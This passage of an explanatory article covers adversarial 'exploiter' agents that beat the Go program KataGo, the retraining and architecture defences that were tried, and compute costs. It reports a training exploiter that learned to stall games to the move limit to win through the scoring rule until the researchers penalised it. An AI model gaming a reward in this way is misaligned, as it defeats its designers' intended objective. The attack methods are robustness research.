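Training against easier victims also seems to have prepared the exploiter for harder ones. In test games against the defended KataGo with 4,096 visits, the exploiter's average margin of defeat gradually shrank before its win rate rose sharply. Wang and colleagues didn't train it to lose by less, so the smaller margins are a sign that it was improving before the win rate showed it.

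### Starting from an exploiter of a previous version

After KataGo's developers retrained the program to resist the cyclic attack, Wang and colleagues continued training the cyclic-adversary against the new networks. Partway through this training, a newer KataGo network came out, which gave them two possible starting points. They could continue the existing run against the newest network, or repeat the additional training with it as the only victim, starting without search.

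Continuing the existing run produced a higher win rate than the repeated run, although Wang and colleagues give no figure for the latter. This is the closest these experiments come to a direct comparison of starting weights, and it suggests that training against an intermediate version helped. But the two options also differed in their curricula and in how much training came before them.

An old exploiter's weights also carry over its old strategy. This is an advantage if the developer has only partly fixed the weakness, since the exploiter may need only a small change to win again. It could be a disadvantage if the fix works and the new victim has some unrelated weakness, because the exploiter would start with a strategy that no longer wins. Its weights would still encode more about Go than random weights do.

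### Separating the effects

None of these experiments varies only the starting weights or only the curriculum, and there appears to be no published experiment with search-based exploiters that does. The best evidence for curricula comes from Timbers and colleagues, who trained Go exploiters with and without one. They don't report how long each of the curriculum's seven stages lasted. If each had the usual 100,000 training steps, the exploiter with the curriculum trained for seven times as long as the others, and some of its advantage may have come from the extra training.

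Wang and colleagues had no run without a curriculum for comparison. Their successful attacks combined random starting weights, a curriculum and auxiliary targets, so the results show that the combination works but not which parts are necessary. Comparing the two groups' results doesn't show this either, because their victims, networks and training budgets all differed.

Warm starts also make training effort harder to use as a measure of robustness. Wang and colleagues report 2,223 GPU-days for the cyclic-adversary, which covers its training from random weights through every stage of the curriculum. An exploiter that started as a copy of KataGo would win about half its games with no further training, but only because it inherited at least 15,881 GPU-days of KataGo's own training. Anyone comparing the training effort of these two exploiters would need to count the inherited training or state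 that the second had a head start.

KataGo's public checkpoints allow a cleaner experiment. One could train six-block exploiters from random weights and from checkpoint 63, each with and without a curriculum, against the same defended victim. All four versions would need several runs each and the same total compute, including the early stages of the curriculum. Comparing the exploits as well as the win rates would show whether the run from checkpoint 63 found the seki weakness because of its starting weights or by chance.

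## Attacks on victims retrained to resist

A developer who knows how an exploiter wins can retrain the victim on positions from the exploiter's games. The old exploiter will then probably start losing, but this doesn't show that the new victim is less exploitable. Exploitability depends on a best response to the current victim, and the old exploiter learned to beat the version before retraining.

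Always playing paper averages +0.25 against the player who chooses rock half the time. Suppose this player notices the losses and switches to scissors half the time, with rock and paper a quarter of the time each. Paper now averages −0.25, but always playing rock averages +0.25, so exploitability hasn't changed. If the player switched to scissors every time, paper would lose every game, while exploitability would rise from 0.25 to 1.

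A test of a retrained victim therefore needs an exploiter that has trained against the new version.

### KataGo's first retraining

In mid-December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that 0.08% of self-play games started from positions where a cyclic attack was already under way. Wang and colleagues report that he picked these positions by hand from the cyclic-adversary's games and spent hours adding contrasting examples, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found other ring positions. According to a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, a LessWrong post about the attack, the network's predictions had changed dramatically in many of these positions after two months of retraining and were still improving.

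The original cyclic-adversary soon stopped winning:

| KataGo network | Victim's visits per move | Old exploiter's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last network before the retraining | 200 | 50 of 50 |
| May 2023 | No search | 118 of 2,000 |
| May 2023 | 32 | 0 of 50 |
| May 2023 | 1,600 | 0 of 400 |

Wang and colleagues continued training the exploiter, first against a network from partway through the retraining and then against the May 2023 network, which searched up to 2,048 visits per move. After 1,154.9 more GPU-days, the exploiter won 188 of 400 games (47%) at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 (17.5%) at 100,000. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure is about 7% to 33%.

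A 47% win rate gives no useful bound on exploitability, but KataGo still lost large rings in these games, so the weakness had survived. The attack changed only slightly, with the ring now near the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner. The exploiter also became more specialised, with its win rate against the original KataGo network falling from 97.3% to 56%.

### What the new wins cost

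The original attack had reached a 94% win rate at 4,096 visits after 1,206 GPU-days. The further training used about as much compute and started from a fully trained exploiter, but reached only half that win rate.

The gap would probably be wider at higher win rates, because the win rate rose only logarithmically with compute. Wang and colleagues extended the curve by eye and guessed that a win rate above 90% might take around 10,000 GPU-days, about eight times what the original attack needed.

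That guess is very rough. Two crashes during training wasted some of the compute. The May 2023 victim also had 60 blocks instead of 40, so each of its moves took more computation, and part of the extra compute was due to the victim's size rather than its new resistance.

### A longer course of the same defence

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, starting with KataGo's own retraining. The victims were KataGo networks from December 2023 and May 2024. Since the retraining began, they had trained on 3.3 and 4.7 times as much data, respectively, as the May 2023 network.

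Three exploiters were trained with the same method as before, but from different starting weights. The *gift-adversary* started from a checkpoint 164 GPU-days into the cyclic-adversary's training. That checkpoint could beat KataGo without search but hadn't yet learned to attack rings, so it was freer to find a different attack. The *continuous-adversary* and the *big-adversary* both started from the exploiter that had won 47% of its games against the May 2023 network.

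| Exploiter | Victim | Additional GPU-days | Win rate at each victim visit count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift-adversary | December 2023 | 1,697 | 91% at 512 |
| Continuous-adversary | December 2023 | 1,098 | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 |
| Big-adversary | May 2024 | 293 | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 |

Only the gift-adversary found a new kind of weakness. It sets up a position where KataGo needlessly plays a stone that lets the exploiter capture two. KataGo would normally take one stone back, but that would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. A group of the exploiter's stones that had looked dead then survives. KataGo's network receives the forbidden moves as part of its input, and the gift wouldn't benefit KataGo even without the rule.

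The gift attack fails against large searches, and its win rate drops sharply beyond 1,024 visits. It works only if KataGo searches the area enough to choose the gift, but not enough to find the disastrous result a few moves later. In a cyclic attack, the capture can come many more moves later, which makes it harder for search to find.

For part of its training, the gift-adversary learned to stall rather than win. It prolonged games to the 900-move limit with long series of captures and recaptures, and the program then scored the unfinished board. Tseng and colleagues worried that this scoring could reward positions that would lose if play continued. They first counted games that reached the limit as losses, which cut the share of such games from 59% to 22%. They then penalised these games more heavily than any ordinary loss, which eliminated them.

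The other two exploiters still captured rings. The continuous-adversary almost always built the same shape inside the ring, perhaps because fewer versions of the attack still worked after the retraining.

In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift and continuous attacks to KataGo's training. Against the May network, the continuous-adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift-adversary lost all 200 of its games at 512 visits. The big-adversary then beat the same network by building a larger, oblong ring.

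This adversary needed only 293 GPU-days beyond the exploiter of May 2023, although its victim had trained on attack positions for a year longer. This makes the earlier guess of 10,000 GPU-days look too high. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the continuous-adversary took longer because its curriculum was long and it happened to settle on a narrow attack that was hard to improve. They don't think the December network was harder to exploit.

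### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

KataGo's developer could train the network only against attacks that someone had already found. For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training a victim and training an exploiter, so that each new attack became training material for the next victim. They started with the original KataGo network and the cyclic-adversary and ran nine rounds.

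In each round, the victim played 82% of its training games against itself and 18% against a frozen copy of the latest exploiter. It learned from both sides' moves in self-play but only from its own moves against the exploiter, so those games supplied about 10% of its training data. A larger share of games against the exploiter tended to weaken the victim's ordinary play. The new exploiter then trained against the new victim, starting from the previous exploiter's weights.

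Every victim quickly learned to beat the exploiter it trained against, winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits, but rarely all of them. Over the nine rounds, training the exploiters took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 used to train the victims.

The exploiters from rounds five, six and eight did badly against their own victims when those victims used 16 or more visits of search. But the ninth exploiter, which trained for longer, could beat all nine victims even when they used large searches, so the earlier exploiters had probably got stuck on poor versions of the attack. A developer who had stopped before the ninth round could have wrongly concluded that the defence was working.

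Tseng and colleagues also trained two exploiters without access to the intermediate victims, as an outside attacker would have to. The *atari-adversary* started from the same early checkpoint as the gift-adversary, and the *stall-adversary* started from the finished cyclic-adversary.

| Exploiter of the final victim | Additional GPU-days | Win rate at 512 visits | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate at 65,536 visits |
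|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth-round exploiter | 1,005 | – | 59% | 42% |
| Atari-adversary | 1,237 | 81% | 4% | – |
| Stall-adversary | 211 | 91% | 5% | – |

All three attacks capture a ring of the victim's stones, but the shapes inside and around the ring differ. These differences hardly matter to a human defender, but what the victims learned about one version didn't reliably carry over to the next. The atari-adversary leaves many of its own stones in *atari*, meaning they can be captured on the next move. KataGo could save its ring by capturing some of them, but instead it protects a connection that it doesn't need. The stall-adversary passes on its first few moves. When it plays Black, it relies on a KataGo setting that stops the victim from passing in reply, which would end the game and give White the win on compensation points.

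The ninth exploiter's 59% win rate is modest because the original, undefended KataGo wins 66% of its games against the final victim when both use 4,096 visits. It does so because retraining lowered the victim's rating by about 107 Elo points. The original KataGo's win rate therefore gives a higher lower bound on the victim's exploitability than the exploiter's does, and the exploiter's wins matter mainly as evidence that the victim still misjudges rings.

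Tseng and colleagues also tried starting an exploiter from its victim's weights, using the original KataGo network. Its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps, though their other exploiters had made clear progress by then. The exploiter might have improved later, but the result is consistent with the concern that a copy of the victim shares its blind spots.

### A different kind of network

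The third defence changed the network instead of the training data. KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and other programs with the cyclic weakness all use convolutional networks, as FAR AI's *Vision transformer* page points out. A convolutional layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points, so information about a large ring has to spread around it layer by layer. A *vision transformer* divides the board into small patches, and each patch can take information directly from any other. If the convolutional design caused the mistake, a transformer might avoid it.

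Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer by self-play for 563 GPU-days, including the time spent training the smaller networks they used to get it started. With 65,536 visits, it played at about the level of a top professional and won two of three games against professionals.

The original cyclic-adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of its games when the new transformer program used 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 409 GPU-days, repeatedly doubling the victim's search from 1 visit to 2,048. The retrained adversary won 78% of games when the victim used 65,536 visits, again by capturing rings. It also beat a small convolutional network that they had trained for comparison, so the flaw it exploited wasn't specific to transformers.

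The error can depend on a single stone. On an 11×11 board, the transformer with 512 visits gave White a 79.9% chance of winning a position that Black wins. Swapping one stone broke the ring, and the estimate fell to 1.7%.

The experiment makes it unlikely that convolution alone causes the weakness, but it doesn't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid it. This victim also had far less training than KataGo, and the attack's additional training alone used 73% as much compute as the victim's entire training.

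### Failed defences or more expensive attacks

If the defences were meant to produce a program that doesn't make blunders an ordinary player would avoid, all three failed. An amateur can stop the ring attacks by capturing the small group inside the ring first, and the gift attack by not offering the stones.

Pelrine also reproduced several of the attacks without computer help. He beat the December 2023 network with the big-adversary's strategy on his third attempt, with KataGo using 4,096 visits. The transformer was the easiest to beat, even at 65,536 visits. The continuous-adversary's strategy took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits, and the gift attack worked for him only when KataGo played without search.

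The defences can also be read as having made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary on LessWrong, gives both readings, reporting that every defence lost to a new exploiter but that finding one took more training compute than attacking the undefended KataGo.

The atari-adversary allows the closest comparison because it inherited only 164 GPU-days of training and never trained against the intermediate victims. It won more than 60% of games against the final victim at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days in total, less than the cyclic-adversary needed to learn to exploit the original KataGo. Nine rounds of retraining therefore hadn't increased the compute needed to beat a victim using a small search. At 4,096 visits, however, the atari-adversary won only 4% of games after 1,401 GPU-days, while the cyclic-adversary had won 94% against the original KataGo after 1,206.

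Even the increase at 4,096 visits may be partly due to bad luck. The cyclic-adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found an attack that worked against large searches, and the atari-adversary's training may have ended before a similar jump. The ninth-round exploiter shows that attacks that work against large searches exist for the same victim.

The compute required for an attack also depends on whether the attacker already has a trained exploiter. Training the big-adversary took only 293 GPU-days, but it started from an exploiter that had taken 3,378 GPU-days to train. Nobody has reported training an exploiter from random weights against a retrained KataGo network, so the total compute required for a first attack on one is unknown.

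Blocking a known attack takes far fewer resources than finding a new one, which favours the developer for as long as retraining continues. This advantage ends when the developer freezes and releases a network, because an attacker can then train against that version for as long as they like. Tseng and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, a victim that keeps updating while attackers are trying to learn an exploit. A win rate measured against such a victim might not hold after later updates.

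### KataGo networks since May 2024

The May 2024 network appears to be the newest KataGo network targeted in a published attack. KataGo's developers began releasing stronger networks with a larger, 28-block design that month, but Tseng and colleagues left these out because using them would have required changes to their modified version of KataGo. Nobody appears to have published results for KataGo's 2025 or 2026 networks against the cyclic attack, the gift attack or any newer attack, so it is unknown how exploitable they are.

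KataGo's software has since added support for transformer networks. Neither the experiment with the 16-layer transformer nor *ResTNet* (2024), a separate project that Tseng and colleagues cite, gives much reason to expect this change alone to remove the weakness. The *ResTNet* network, which combines convolution with a transformer, was more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but still misjudged some ring positions.

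The big-adversary would be a natural starting point for a new test. Its win rate against a current network before any further training would show whether KataGo has learned to stop that attack. Training it for another 293 GPU-days against the current network would show whether finding a new version still takes as little compute as it did in 2024.
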